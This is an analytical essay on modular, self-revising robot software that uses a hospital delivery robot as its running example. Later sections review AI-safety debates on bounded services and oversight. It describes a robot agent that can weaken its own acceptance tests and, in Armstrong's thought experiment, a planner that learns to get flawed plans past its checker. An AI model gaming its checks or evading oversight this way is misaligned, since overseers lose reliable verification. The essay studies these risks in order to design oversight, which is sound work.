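Coding agents can now write programs that pass every test their developers have set. In *MARGIN*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2026) reran ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 on 80 simulated tasks. The agent tried each program on 15 starting scenes, and a new version replaced the current one only if it succeeded in more of them. In 69% of 304 decisions about whether to replace a program, the current one had already succeeded in all 15 scenes. No new version could beat that score, so the rule would have rejected any new version, whether it was better or worse.

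Of the 80 final programs, 78 had passed all 15 development tests, but those 78 programs accounted for 53 of the 73 failures in 4,000 new episodes. Their failure rate was only about 1.4%, whereas the two programs that had not passed every test failed in 20 of their 100 episodes. The tests had identified the two worst programs but could not rank the other 78, which all had the same score.

Fifteen tests are too few to detect rare failures. A program that fails one time in twenty has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of passing all of them, and developers would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. For a program that fails one time in a thousand, they would need about 3,000. Hu and colleagues' rule would block improvements at even higher failure rates, because it requires a new program to win by a margin. A program that succeeds in 27 of 30 episodes could never be replaced, because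 the new one would need 31 successes.

Duan and colleagues looked for more information in the runs that had succeeded. They gave each program a near-miss margin:

m = the smallest value of 1 − T/1,000 among its successful development runs

T is the number of control steps a run took, and 1,000 is the limit. A program whose slowest success took 990 steps has a margin of 0.01. Among programs that had passed every development test, those with margins below 0.25 failed in 4.00% of new episodes, and the rest failed in 1.35%. The first rate is about three times the second, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.03 to 7.85, so the true difference could be very small or very large.

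They then asked the agent to repair programs with low margins. A repair had to succeed in all 15 scenes, raise the margin by at least 0.02 (20 steps), and pass an audit of how the agent had produced the code. In new episodes, the repaired programs used 10.7% fewer steps in the first round of repairs and about 15% fewer in the second. The success rate rose only from 94.0% to 94.8% in the first round and from 97.5% to 97.7% in the second, and the confidence intervals for both changes include zero.

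Selecting for speed also had a drawback in the first round. Failures at or near the time limit fell from 3.3% to 0.8% of episodes, but other failures, in which the task remained incomplete, rose from 2.7% to 4.4%. Some programs had apparently become faster but no better at finishing the task. Training *open door* for speed similarly favoured the shove.

Extra tests helped a little. In the second round, Duan and colleagues ran each repaired program and its predecessor on 20 additional scenes, and rejected the repair if it lost more successes than it gained. Repaired programs had been failing in 0.68% of episodes where their predecessors had succeeded, and this screening cut the rate to 0.43%. The screening required 2,960 extra simulated runs, which would take about two days on a real robot at one minute each.

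### Finding the module to change

Even a good acceptance test can't help if the agent keeps changing the wrong module. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulation in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. They tested 631 configurations across nine tasks, keeping the revision loop the same while varying the model, the skills it received, the feedback and the order of training.

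The success rate of an agent's first program poorly predicted how well the agent would repair it. On five of the tasks, four agents started with overall success rates between 43% and 45%. After two rounds of feedback, Claude Opus 5 (on one of its settings) reached 74%, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64%, GPT-6 Astra reached 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 46%. Programs written by people reached 82%.

The researchers also compared three kinds of feedback, giving the agent one result for the whole episode, one for each movement, or one for each skill. The figures below are success rates in scenes that the agent had not used for revision.

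| Task | Per episode | Per movement | Per skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hanging a tool | 7 | 45 | 90 |
| Packing syringes | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Meshing gears | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Inserting a USB-C connector | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Routing a cable | 17 | 0 | 27 |
| Overall | 25 | 36 | 52 |

In the tool-hanging task, the program failed because it misjudged the position of the ring on a wrench. Agents that received only the final result kept rewriting the last movement, where the failure became visible. Agents that received feedback on each skill could see the faulty estimate and correct it. In syringe packing, the final position of the syringe showed what had gone wrong, and agents that received only the final result did best.

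These results partly support the claim that modules make repair easier, because the most useful feedback overall was divided by skill. But all three groups worked on programs made of skills, so the experiment can't show whether a modular program is easier to repair than a monolithic one.

The agents also tended to patch the structure they started with. In another experiment, some agents first wrote programs using exact positions from the simulator and then adapted them to camera images. During the adaptation, their programs grew only from an average of 12.0 skills to 12.7, while programs written for camera images from the start ended with 16.1. The inherited structure helped on four of seven tasks and hurt on three. In a kitchen task, these agents kept a grasp that needed more precision than the cameras could provide, and they succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 62% for agents that had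 used camera images throughout.

When syringes hit the edge of a container, agents usually added safety distances, fixed heights and retries. They did not build a general model of what the arm and syringe might collide with. Recursia's generality check might reject some of these distances and heights, but not the retries. Each patch may pass its own test, and experiments on code decay examine what happens to a program as such patches accumulate.

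### Letting the robot replace the checks

Some systems accept new code before it has a long record of success. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe RATs, a team of agents that invents practice tasks for a robot and saves code from successful attempts as "experimental" skills. Skills that keep succeeding become "verified", while those that keep failing become "deprecated" and can't be used in future plans. RATs succeeded in 43.8% of attempts on one simulated benchmark and 38.0% on another, compared with 23.2% and 21.0% for an agent that had not practised. In preliminary real-world trials, adding the practised skills to another agent raised its success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

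A trial period suits a simulator, where a bad skill wastes only computing time. In a hospital, the robot would be testing *open door* on doors with people behind them. Shoving the door would also become "verified", because it nearly always opens the door. Zhang and colleagues freeze the skill library before giving the robot outside tasks, so it at least can't use new experimental skills on them.

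The preprint *Toward Zero Fixed Code* proposes giving a robot much more freedom to change its own code. The robot saves its code along with the prompts, objectives, logs and feedback that produced it. It can use a language model to replace its task code, the scheduler that decides what runs when, and the update policy that governs how the code changes. If new code is faulty, the robot returns to an earlier version without stopping.

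The researchers tested this on 11 episodes in which the task kept changing. Their robot succeeded in all of them, after seven updates and one return to an earlier version, while a robot with fixed code succeeded in three. This shows that revising code can help a robot adapt, but not that the robot needed to revise its scheduler or update policy. A better comparison would be with a robot that could revise its task modules but not those two parts.

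Under this framework, engineers can no longer claim that learning stays within its module. In the hospital robot, the mission layer acts as the scheduler. If the robot could rewrite that layer, a change prompted by a slow lift might alter the order of deliveries or send the robot past the operating theatre. Engineers could still test small modules separately, and the saved history might help them trace faults. But they could no longer assume that only *open door* had changed, so a new fault might have come from elsewhere.

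A robot that can replace its update policy can also change the acceptance tests. Suppose the policy requires an improvement of four successes, and the agent's changes keep gaining only three. The agent could lower the requirement to three, and every later change would face a weaker test. Recursia allows a limited form of this, because its acceptance criteria can change between rounds but not during a comparison. Returning to an earlier version would restore the original requirement, but only if a check that the agent can't edit detects that the requirement has changed.

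## What can be proved about a robot built from learned modules

A proof covers every case its model describes, including those nobody has tested. Engineers would therefore like to test each learned module separately and then prove properties of the whole robot. They can do this if every module satisfies a strict enough contract.

### A contract for each module

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward for the outcomes designers want. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) showed how to combine policies trained this way into one system with a guaranteed success rate. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to robots that see only part of their surroundings.

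A module in this framework has a set of entry conditions, a set of exit conditions, a time limit and a learned policy. People specify everything except the policy before training starts. The module's contract, or subtask specification, is

P(module c reaches an exit condition in time, starting from s) ≥ p_c, for every entry condition s

Here s is a complete state of the robot and its surroundings, and p_c is the lowest acceptable success rate for module c. If p_c for *ride lift* is 0.98, the module must succeed at least 98% of the time from every starting state that its entry conditions allow, not just on average.

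The exit conditions of one module must also lie either wholly inside or wholly outside the entry conditions of another. For example, if *ride lift* can start only with the arm folded, *open door* can lead into it only if its exit conditions require the arm to be folded, rather than allowing it to be either folded or stretched out.

Neary and colleagues then build a high-level model of the task. Each high-level state groups together all the robot's states from which the same modules can start. Running module c moves the robot to the next high-level state with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. The model contains no camera images or motor commands, so standard planning algorithms can search it for the best sequence of modules. In the hospital robot, the mission layer would follow that sequence.

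If every module meets its contract, their theorem says that

P(the real system completes the task) ≥ P(the model reaches its goal)

The proof follows each route through the model one module at a time. Whenever *open door* finishes successfully, the robot meets one of the entry conditions of *ride lift*, so *ride lift* succeeds with probability at least p_c. Multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound on the route's probability of success. If the mission layer sometimes chooses different routes, adding up their bounds gives a bound for the whole task.

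The bound holds even if the modules' successes aren't independent. *Open door* may tend to leave the robot in positions that make *ride lift* harder, but the contract for *ride lift* covers even the hardest starting position it allows. In the model, the mission ends if a module runs out of time, so a robot that can retry may do better than the bound.

The theorem gives bounded learning a precise meaning. Engineers can retrain *open door* as often as they like, and the guarantee for the errand holds as long as each new version meets the old contract. They don't have to test *ride lift* again, even if the robot now reaches it 30 centimetres closer to the wall. But the original test of *ride lift* must have covered all its entry conditions, including positions where the old *open door* never left the robot.

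### Five modules and one retraining

Suppose an errand uses *collect tray*, *open door*, *ride lift*, *follow corridor* and *hand over tray*, in that order. Each succeeds with probability at least 0.98 from every one of its entry conditions. The robot therefore completes the errand with a probability of at least

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

Engineers then retrain *open door* to make it faster. It still gets through the doorway 98% of the time, but in 10% of those successes it leaves the arm stretched out, which is outside the entry conditions of *ride lift*. The probability that it meets its exit conditions is now only 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.882. The guarantee for the errand falls to

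0.98 × 0.882 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.814

Both versions score 98% on a test that checks only whether the robot got through the doorway. When the test also checks the arm, the new version scores 88% and fails. About 30 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the outstretched arm at least once.

The robot may still complete more than 81% of its errands, because *ride lift* might sometimes work with the arm outstretched. But engineers can't guarantee this without testing *ride lift* from that position.

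Long errands need much stricter contracts for each module. If an errand runs twenty modules, each with a guaranteed success rate of 0.98, the guaranteed rate for the whole errand is only 0.668. To raise that to 0.95, each module would need a success rate of about 0.9974, which means failing about once in 390 runs. Engineers would need nearly 1,200 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a single module was that reliable.

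### A labyrinth with lava

Neary and colleagues tested their method in a simulated labyrinth. The system had to travel from one corner to another with a success rate of at least 0.95, and touching lava ended the attempt. It had twelve modules, each for crossing part of the labyrinth. In the simplest version, the labyrinth was a grid with 1,600 states, and each time the system chose an action, there was a 10% chance that it would take a different one.

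Their program first sets a required success rate for each module, searching for the lowest total that still lets the high-level model reach 0.95. Modules that the chosen route doesn't use have no requirement, so the program doesn't train them.

At first, the program chose the shortest route, which used four modules and passed through the lava rooms. The module for the upper lava room had to reach 0.97, but it reached only 0.88 after its full budget of 500,000 training steps, because the random slips kept putting the robot in danger.

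The program then recorded 0.88 as the most that this module could achieve and solved the planning problem again. With that limit, no route through the room could reach 0.95, so the program switched to a longer route without lava. This route used five other modules, each required to reach 0.99 (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951), and after training they met the target. In the hospital, the same procedure might show that *open door* can't reliably handle a heavy fire door and send the robot down another corridor.

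If no route can meet the target, the program stops and reports that the problem has no solution. People then have to accept a lower success rate, allow more training or divide the task differently.

The researchers also tried two harder versions. In one, the system saw only images of its immediate surroundings. The lava-room module reached 0.94, which gave a predicted 0.91 for the whole route, so the program again switched to the longer route. In the other, the system had to push a ball through the labyrinth. A module finished only when the ball was within 0.5 metres of a set point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. Without the speed limit, a module could have met its exit conditions by sending the ball into the next room too fast for the next module to control.

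The modular system also needed much less training than a single policy for the whole labyrinth. On the grid, it met the target in under 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for the single policy. With the ball, it needed 450,000 steps, while the single policy hadn't met the target after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues call this "not a fair comparison", because people had given the modular system the entry and exit conditions, which amount to a list of useful intermediate goals.

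In a final experiment, the researchers arranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths. By the fourth, every module the program needed already existed, so it could plan a route and predict that the system would meet the target before the system had taken a step there. This worked because a room was identical wherever it appeared, and each policy measured its position from the room's entrance. Two hospital lifts, however, may differ in their doors, floors and waiting crowds, so the contract for *ride lift* might hold in one but not the other.

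### Estimated success rates

The theorem requires a success rate that holds from every entry condition, but the experiments could only estimate it. On the grid, the researchers ran each trained module 300 times from randomly chosen entry conditions, which measures its average success rate across those conditions.

The average can hide a serious failure. Suppose *ride lift* can start from 50 positions and always fails from one of them. Its average success rate is 98%, but its highest valid value of p_c is zero. If a retrained *open door* always leaves the robot in that one position, every errand will fail, even though both modules passed their tests.

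Random variation in the test runs adds a smaller error. A module that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has an estimated success rate of 0.99, but its true rate could plausibly be 0.97. If a task needs five modules to succeed and each has a rate of 0.97, the guaranteed success rate for the whole task is only 0.86.

In the grid labyrinth, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates, which is good evidence for estimates made from a short list of starting positions. In the ball version, a module could start from infinitely many combinations of position and speed, and Neary and colleagues describe their estimates as rough.

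They also assume that something stops a module when it reaches its exit conditions. A system that has only images as input may not be able to detect when this happens, and the researchers left this problem to some outside mechanism. The hospital robot would need a reliable way to detect that its arm is folded.

A contract about where a module finishes doesn't restrict how it gets there. By default, shoving a door open would satisfy the contract for *open door*. The modules avoided lava because the researchers had counted touching it as failure. If designers added a limit on force in the same way, the theorem would cover that too.

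### Learning after the proof

A robot can also learn by changing its plan, which determines what it does next. VASO, for example, runs a model checker on plans written from its revised skills. Around 2000, Diana Gordon (now Diana Spears) studied when a robot could safely skip such a check. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human.

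Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The first rover collects samples far away and passes them to the second, which carries them to the lander. Each robot's plan is a finite state machine in which every transition has a condition. Under one rule, the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. Under another, whenever the first rover delivers samples, the lander must eventually receive something.

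Gordon proved that removing a transition, or narrowing its condition, preserves every rule that the plan already satisfied. The new plan allows only behaviour that the old plan allowed, which the checker has already approved. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without rechecking the rules. However, a plan with no possible behaviour left also breaks no rules, so the learner has to check separately that the plan is still usable.

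Adding a transition, or widening the condition on an existing one, can allow behaviour that nobody has checked. For example, a new shortcut between two corridors might take the delivery robot through an operating theatre.

Some changes preserve rules about what the robot must never do, but not rules about what it must eventually do. Suppose the robot used to leave the ground floor by any lift, and it learns to stay where it is when the nearest lift is full. Staying put gives it no new way into an operating theatre, so the rule "never enter an operating theatre" still holds. But the robot might now wait forever, so the rule "eventually deliver the medicines" may no longer hold.

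| Change to a plan | "Never" rules | "Eventually" rules | Several machines learning separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition or narrow its condition | Still hold | Still hold | Still hold |
| Stay in the same state instead of leaving it | Still hold | Check again | Check both |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state | Still hold | Check again | Check both |
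| Move a condition to a new transition into another state | Check again | Check again | Check both |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Check again | Check again | Check both |

The last column differs because a change that is harmless within one plan can create a new combination of actions with another plan. In Gordon's example, the lander normally stops transmitting when the carrier rover has received samples and is about to deliver them. If the lander learns to keep transmitting instead, its own plan gains no new action, but the carrier can now deliver while the lander is transmitting, which breaks the rule. The same problem could arise between two delivery robots that share a lift.

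When a change needs checking, the checker can often start from the states the change affects and follow what happens next, instead of searching the whole plan again. Gordon reports that one such method was up to half a billion times faster than a full check.

Even so, large systems are still hard to verify. The two rovers and the lander have 2, 2 and 3 states, giving only 12 combinations. Ten machines with ten states each would have 10 billion. In an interview with MIRI, a research institute that works on AI safety, Spears said that the plans in her experiments were tiny compared with real ones. She had found formal methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems and had come to favour checks while a system is running.

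Her results apply to changes that engineers can describe as edits to states and transitions. A coding agent might make such edits if a task module is written as a state machine. But when training adjusts thousands of numbers in the neural network inside *open door*, there is no transition to inspect, and the table above doesn't show whether the change is safe.

### Replacing a module in a behaviour tree

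Behaviour trees, which try actions in a set order, allow a similar proof about replacing whole modules. Each branch of the tree returns success, failure or "running". A sequence starts its next branch only if the current one succeeds, and a fallback does so only if the current one fails. The delivery robot could use a fallback to try the main lift first, then the service lift if that fails.

Biggar and colleagues define a module as a part of a controller that presents a fixed interface to everything outside it. They prove that the modules of a behaviour tree are exactly its branches, including the smaller branches within them. The rest of the tree responds only to the result a branch returns, not to the steps inside it. Biggar and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the modules in a wider class of controllers. Engineers can use it to check whether the module boundaries in their diagram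 exist in the program's decision logic.

A new module can safely replace an old one if it guarantees everything the old one guaranteed and gives each report under exactly the same circumstances. Every rule already proved for the whole controller then remains true. Engineers don't need to know what those rules are, so they could keep a library of approved replacements.

Biggar and colleagues demonstrate this with a design for a solar-powered drone. The drone must be on the ground whenever its battery is empty, stay either on the ground or at high altitude during storms, and eventually photograph a target. Their initial design seemed sensible, but the model checker found a case where wind and a low battery occurred together. The drone responded to the wind first, by climbing, and its battery ran out in the air.

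They changed the order so that the drone checked its battery first. The checker then found that a drone with a low battery would land and not take off again, so it would never take the photograph. They fixed this by adding a step that made the drone climb again, and this third design passed. When they later replaced parts of the controller, they needed to check only the parts that had changed.

How much rechecking modularity saves depends on how much of the controller a change touches. In the drone's design, the smallest module that contains both "fly to the target" and "take a photograph" has five parts, and a change to both actions could affect all five. If the only module that contains all the changed parts is the whole controller, engineers have to check the whole controller again.

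The proof also depends on assumptions about the drone's actions and the weather. One is that the drone is on the ground one step after it chooses to land. Another is that the weather eventually becomes calm and bright and stays that way. The proof wouldn't cover a learned landing policy that works 98% of the time, because that policy doesn't meet the first assumption. Neary and colleagues' theorem can allow for the 2% of landings that fail, but it gives a probability of success, whereas the drone's proof rules out every violation.

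### Interactions that the contract leaves out

A robot with 20 modules has 190 pairs of modules (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6). If the contracts include everything that matters, engineers can check only the 20 individual modules, because the proof covers the combinations. On the labyrinth grid, a state consisted only of the agent's position and direction, so a complete contract was easy to write.

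Hospital modules also affect one another through the physical world. Suppose *open door* drains the battery by pushing a heavy door. The low battery slows the wheels during *ride lift*, and the lift doors close on the robot. If neither contract mentions the battery, both modules can pass their tests and the calculated guarantee will still be wrong. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this robot, because *ride lift* falls short of its required success rate in some states that its written entry conditions allow.

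Some faults appear only when three modules are combined. *Collect tray* might pick up an unusually heavy tray, *open door* might overheat the arm's motor, and *hand over tray* might then drop the tray because the hot motor can't hold the weight. Tests of each pair of modules could miss this fault, because it occurs only when the tray is heavy and the motor is hot.

Once engineers know about the battery, they can add a minimum charge to the entry and exit conditions, and the theorem will cover it. They need physical tests to find such omissions, and each retraining may create more omissions. In a robot with 20 modules, retraining one affects 19 pairs and 171 triples. Ten five-minute runs of each triple would take about six days of continuous testing, so a hospital that retrained one module every week could use the robot about one day a week.

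## The argument over whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

A contract for *open door* specifies where the module may start, where it must finish and how often it may fail. Some AI safety researchers argue more broadly that people can control an AI system more easily than one general-purpose agent if every part of the system has a narrow task and little time or computing power to do it. Others reply that the danger returns when the parts work together. Most of this argument concerns systems far more capable than a delivery robot, but several of its examples apply equally well to a robot in a hospital.

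### Services instead of a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues at book length for bounded parts. Earlier writers had often pictured advanced AI as one agent pursuing a goal in the world. Many open-ended goals give such an agent reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and increase its own abilities. Drexler proposed that developers instead build many separate services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system, for example, receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Nothing in its training favours gathering resources for later, because doing so would not improve the current translation.

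Drexler also separates learning from use. A development process pools experience from many machines, trains a new version and tests it before release. The released version stays fixed, so *open door* would never change during a shift.

He expects strong optimisation to make services safer, because training that penalises a service for using computing power will remove abilities it doesn't need. But he adds that the training must also penalise unintended effects on people. For example, if training deducts only one point per second, the two-second shove scores −2 and beats the eight-second turn of the handle, which scores −8. Deducting a further ten points for hitting the door would lower the shove's score to −12, but somebody has to think of including that deduction.

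Drexler suggests that models trained to predict human approval could supply many of these costs. But such models can have gaps too. Robometer, the learned scorer described earlier, made a robot choose the wrong object more often.

### Learning ability without knowledge

The earlier *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes limiting what each part knows. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compact a description of a system can be. Developers would use an AI system that can build better AI systems to rewrite a learning system, making it as small as possible while it still passes tests of its ability to learn. Vocabulary, knowledge of history and plans for acting in the world take up space without helping on those tests, so the rewriting should remove them.

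Developers then train each copy of the small learner as a specialist in one subject and control all the information it receives. They can shrink each specialist again so that it stops learning, give it a fixed interface, and restart it between tasks so that nothing carries over. A door specialist would have information about handles, hinges and force but no map of the hospital, and practice with handles could not teach it the route to the operating theatre.

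Drexler warned that some tasks bring in information about the outside world. For example, a camera pointed at hospital doors also records room signs and staff. By 2019, he was also arguing that a system with broad knowledge can still do a narrow task, as translation systems do. Many robot developers now start from broad knowledge. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often build on models trained with internet-scale data that they cannot fully inspect.

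Drexler does not claim in either proposal that bounded parts will make a bounded whole. In 2015, he noted that people could combine safe components into a risky system. In 2019, he expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, and warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. He argues that separate services give people more places to inspect, restrict and replace an AI system. This is easier to defend than a claim that the whole will be bounded, but people would still have to find the harmful interactions.

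### Slack between the parts

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered another reason to keep parts separate. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are normal in any system that runs long enough, and that complexity and tight coupling make them more likely or more severe. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in many ways, and operators see only indirect signs of what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's idea of coupling therefore includes time, which the path count by Stevens and colleagues leaves out.

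For AI, this account favours small modules with pauses between them. Developers could load each module only when a task needs it, then clear its memory or restore its original settings. Each pause would give people or monitoring software a chance to stop the system. If the delivery robot spent five seconds checking its arm, battery and position at each of 20 hand-offs, an errand would take 100 seconds longer. Those checks could catch the outstretched arm and the low battery. They couldn't help during a movement, because a robot can't safely pause halfway through closing lift doors.

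Clearing a module's memory can also cause mistakes. Sinha and colleagues argue that robots need memory to avoid repeating errors. If a robot has no record that somebody loosened a container's lid, it may later pick the container up by the lid.

Even advocates of applying Perrow's work to AI concede that modularity does not solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. For example, the *open door* module would still shove doors after a reset.

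### A planner that learns what its checker accepts

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, challenged the idea of decomposed modules with a thought experiment in *Things that can go wrong with decomposed modules*. One module plans bridges, and another checks the plans and rejects any that it can't finish checking within a time limit. Because of some imperfection, the planner favours not only good plans but also plans that the checker will accept. The checker tends to run out of time on complicated plans, so the planner starts adding summaries and doing some of the checker's calculations in advance. It could then easily start producing plans whose faults the checker misses.

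Armstrong was thinking mainly of a planner that is a superintelligent agent. Ordinary training could produce the same tendency if it rewarded the planner for getting its plans accepted. For example, the planner might be able to submit either a thorough plan or a simplified one with a slight weakness that the checker misses.

| | Thorough plan | Simplified plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the checker accepts it | 90% | 98% |
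| Value of the bridge if somebody builds it | 100 | 95 |
| Score when training rewards acceptance | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Score when training rewards results | 90 | 93.1 |
| Score when training rewards results, assuming acceptance | 100 | 95 |

A reward for acceptance favours the weaker bridge. So does a reward for results, because a rejected plan produces no bridge. Only the last score, which Drexler proposed for AI advisers with human clients, favours the thorough plan. He argued that if training scores advice as though the client had already accepted it, an adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

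The same method should work for a checker module, but developers would have to score rejected plans too, probably in simulation. They would also need a measure of the bridge's value that doesn't come from the checker. Drexler expected competition to favour appealing advice over good advice whenever developers measure success by demand.

A planner also needs information about a checker to exploit it. Armstrong suggests that the planner could submit test plans, or practise on a second checker whose verdicts have no consequences for it. To prevent collusion between AI systems, Drexler recommends many different critics, any one of which can expose a bad answer, and fixed copies of each system that carry no memory from one decision to the next. These measures would also make it harder for a planner to learn about its checkers. But trial-and-error training may expose a planner to thousands of verdicts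 before its release, so a fixed copy can already contain the information it needs. As with the guardrail, developers would have to keep some critics out of training.

Adding critics also causes more good plans to be rejected. If each critic wrongly rejects 5% of sound plans and their mistakes are unrelated, ten critics that can each veto a plan will together reject about 40% of sound plans. If the team then trains the planner to get more plans past the critics, it recreates Armstrong's problem.

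*MedForge-RSI* (2026) similarly concludes, from experience with a self-improving detector of faked medical images, that the checker in such a system can itself fail. The checker therefore needs outside checks, backups and a design simple enough to audit.

Armstrong adds that two modules can affect each other even if the design diagram shows no link between them. Suppose the hospital doesn't connect its patient-records module to the robot's navigation module, but the scheduler can exchange messages with both. If the scheduler can pass on a record and prove where it came from, navigation can still use patient records. To keep the two modules apart, designers have to restrict what the scheduler may forward as well as which modules it connects to.

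### Whether separate services can compete

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), objects that under Drexler's approach, powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo accepts that advanced AI may contain modules, but he doubts that people can choose the best boundaries between them, or even understand those boundaries. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, so he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He also expects many services to need the same abilities, which would make it more efficient to merge the services.

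Drexler's report gives a partial answer, treating end-to-end training as a good way to build parts but not a system that does everything. A car trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball. A separate model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds, where it happens often, and then be used in the car and many other machines.

But Drexler also expects that the most efficient boundaries between areas of expertise will be soft, and that developers will choose them to improve performance rather than to restrict any part. Soft boundaries would be of little use for bounded learning, which needs a firm limit on what each change can affect. A hospital that wants firm boundaries might have to accept a slower robot.

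Ngo's other main worry is the overseer, the service that combines the others. It needs broad knowledge and long-range plans to handle new tasks, and if it pursues a goal of its own, it can use every module to achieve that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a system could compete.

How far this applies to a robot depends on its mission layer. A layer limited to a short list of states that people have rehearsed cannot make its own plans. A language model that generates new sequences of modules is much closer to the overseer Ngo describes, and giving it better modules also increases the harm a bad plan could do.

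Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that the report's general model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. He still thought dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily.

Coding agents for robots partly support both Ngo and Drexler. One general model can write every task module, which fits Ngo's argument about shared abilities. Yet the modules are separate pieces of code that people can read and test, as Drexler wanted. Bounding the modules limits what the robot runs, but not the agent that writes them.

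### Improvements that make the whole worse

Separate modules can also depend on each other through what they have learned. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues, called this dependence "entanglement" and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model combines all its inputs, so changing, adding or removing one can alter how it uses the others.

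Suppose *ride lift* uses a camera and a floor sensor to decide whether a lift has room. Engineers fit a better camera and retrain the module, which now relies almost entirely on images and gives the floor sensor less weight, although the sensor itself hasn't changed. Months later, somebody smears the lens. The old version would have relied more on the floor sensor, but the new one drives the robot into a full lift.

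The 2015 principle mainly describes what happens inside one learned model. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that a similar problem can cross from one model to another. Improving one model can make later models in the same system perform worse, even after engineers retrain the later ones. The experiments included a realistic system that used stereo images to detect cars and pedestrians.

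In an invented example, a vision module always places door handles 10 centimetres too far away, and the arm policy learns to subtract 10 centimetres, so it reaches the handle exactly. A new vision module is wrong by only 4 centimetres, but sometimes too near and sometimes too far. It passes its own test because its error is smaller. Even after retraining, though, the arm misses by 4 centimetres because the direction of the error is unpredictable.

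This is a problem for any rule that accepts a new module because it scores better than the old one. Engineers would need to test the vision module by what the arm can do with its output. A strict contract between the two modules could require that test, but only if the engineers who wrote it realised that a steady error does less harm here than a smaller, erratic one.

*MedForge-RSI* provides a more recent case. After its tenth round of revision, one version of the detector incorporated seven changes at once, each of which was safe on its own. Together, they reversed the balance between wrongly flagging real images and missing fakes. The detector now recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds did not restore the earlier balance.

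This happened in one configuration of an image detector, so we can't infer from it how often robots would have the same trouble. It does show that engineers who approve changes separately also need to test all the changes they plan to release together. Adding one change at a time would make the harmful combination easier to find.

### A wrong mission carried out correctly

Even when every module works, no checker makes a mistake and no two modules interfere with each other, the delivery robot can still do harm if its mission layer has the wrong objective.

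At eight o'clock, the robot has twelve nearby deliveries of vitamins that take five minutes each and one distant delivery of an urgent antibiotic that takes 20. The hospital has set the mission layer to complete as many deliveries as possible by nine. The robot could deliver the antibiotic and eight of the vitamin trays in that hour, but it chooses to deliver all twelve vitamin trays because that makes twelve deliveries instead of nine.

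*Ride lift* takes the robot to the right floors, *open door* turns every handle gently, and *hand over tray* waits for each nurse to take the weight. Retraining these modules to be faster or more reliable wouldn't help, because the robot would still wrongly put the nearby deliveries first. If every module became 10% faster, the robot would finish those deliveries at 8:54 and still have too little time for the distant one.

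Modular code makes this mistake easier to correct. The objective is in one place, so engineers can add a rule putting urgent medicines first, without retraining anything. In a robot trained end to end to maximise deliveries, the same preference would be spread through the policy. Even with modular code, somebody has to notice the mistake first, and the log will show twelve successful deliveries. A rehearsal at the keyboard may not expose it either, because "as many as possible by nine" sounds reasonable until a tester thinks of an urgent tray on a distant ward.

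Sinha and colleagues call such cases misalignment, which can occur even when the user means well. They distinguish a robot with the wrong plan from one that carries out the right plan with the wrong movements. In their example of wrong movements, a robot asked to pick up a bag of crisps grips it so hard that it crushes them. The antibiotic case is a failure of the plan, and the shove is a failure of movement. A force limit on *open door* would therefore prevent the shove but not the patient's wait for the antibiotic.

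### Boundaries that come from training

Sinha and colleagues see a hierarchy as a natural way to divide the work of keeping a robot safe. A high-level planner can apply rules that people understand, while low-level controllers keep the movements physically possible. But the two levels may represent the world differently or run at different speeds, and the robot may then behave dangerously in a way that neither level would cause alone.

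In the hospital, the planner might treat a door as open once the door sensor changes state, while the controller needs a gap of 80 centimetres. Timing can also cause problems. If the planner checks the corridor every two seconds and the robot moves at one metre per second, it can travel two metres on an outdated plan.

Problems like these have encouraged researchers to let training create the boundaries. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, without a hand-written division between planning and movement. World-action models also learn to predict what the robot will observe after it acts. Sinha and colleagues, whose paper is a research agenda rather than an experiment, say it is an open question whether such models can learn divisions that hold up in new situations.

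A learned boundary might remove the disagreement about when a door is open, because one model would learn both the plan and the movement. But it would also remove the written interface between *open door* and *ride lift*, where engineers could require the robot to fold its arm before entering the lift.

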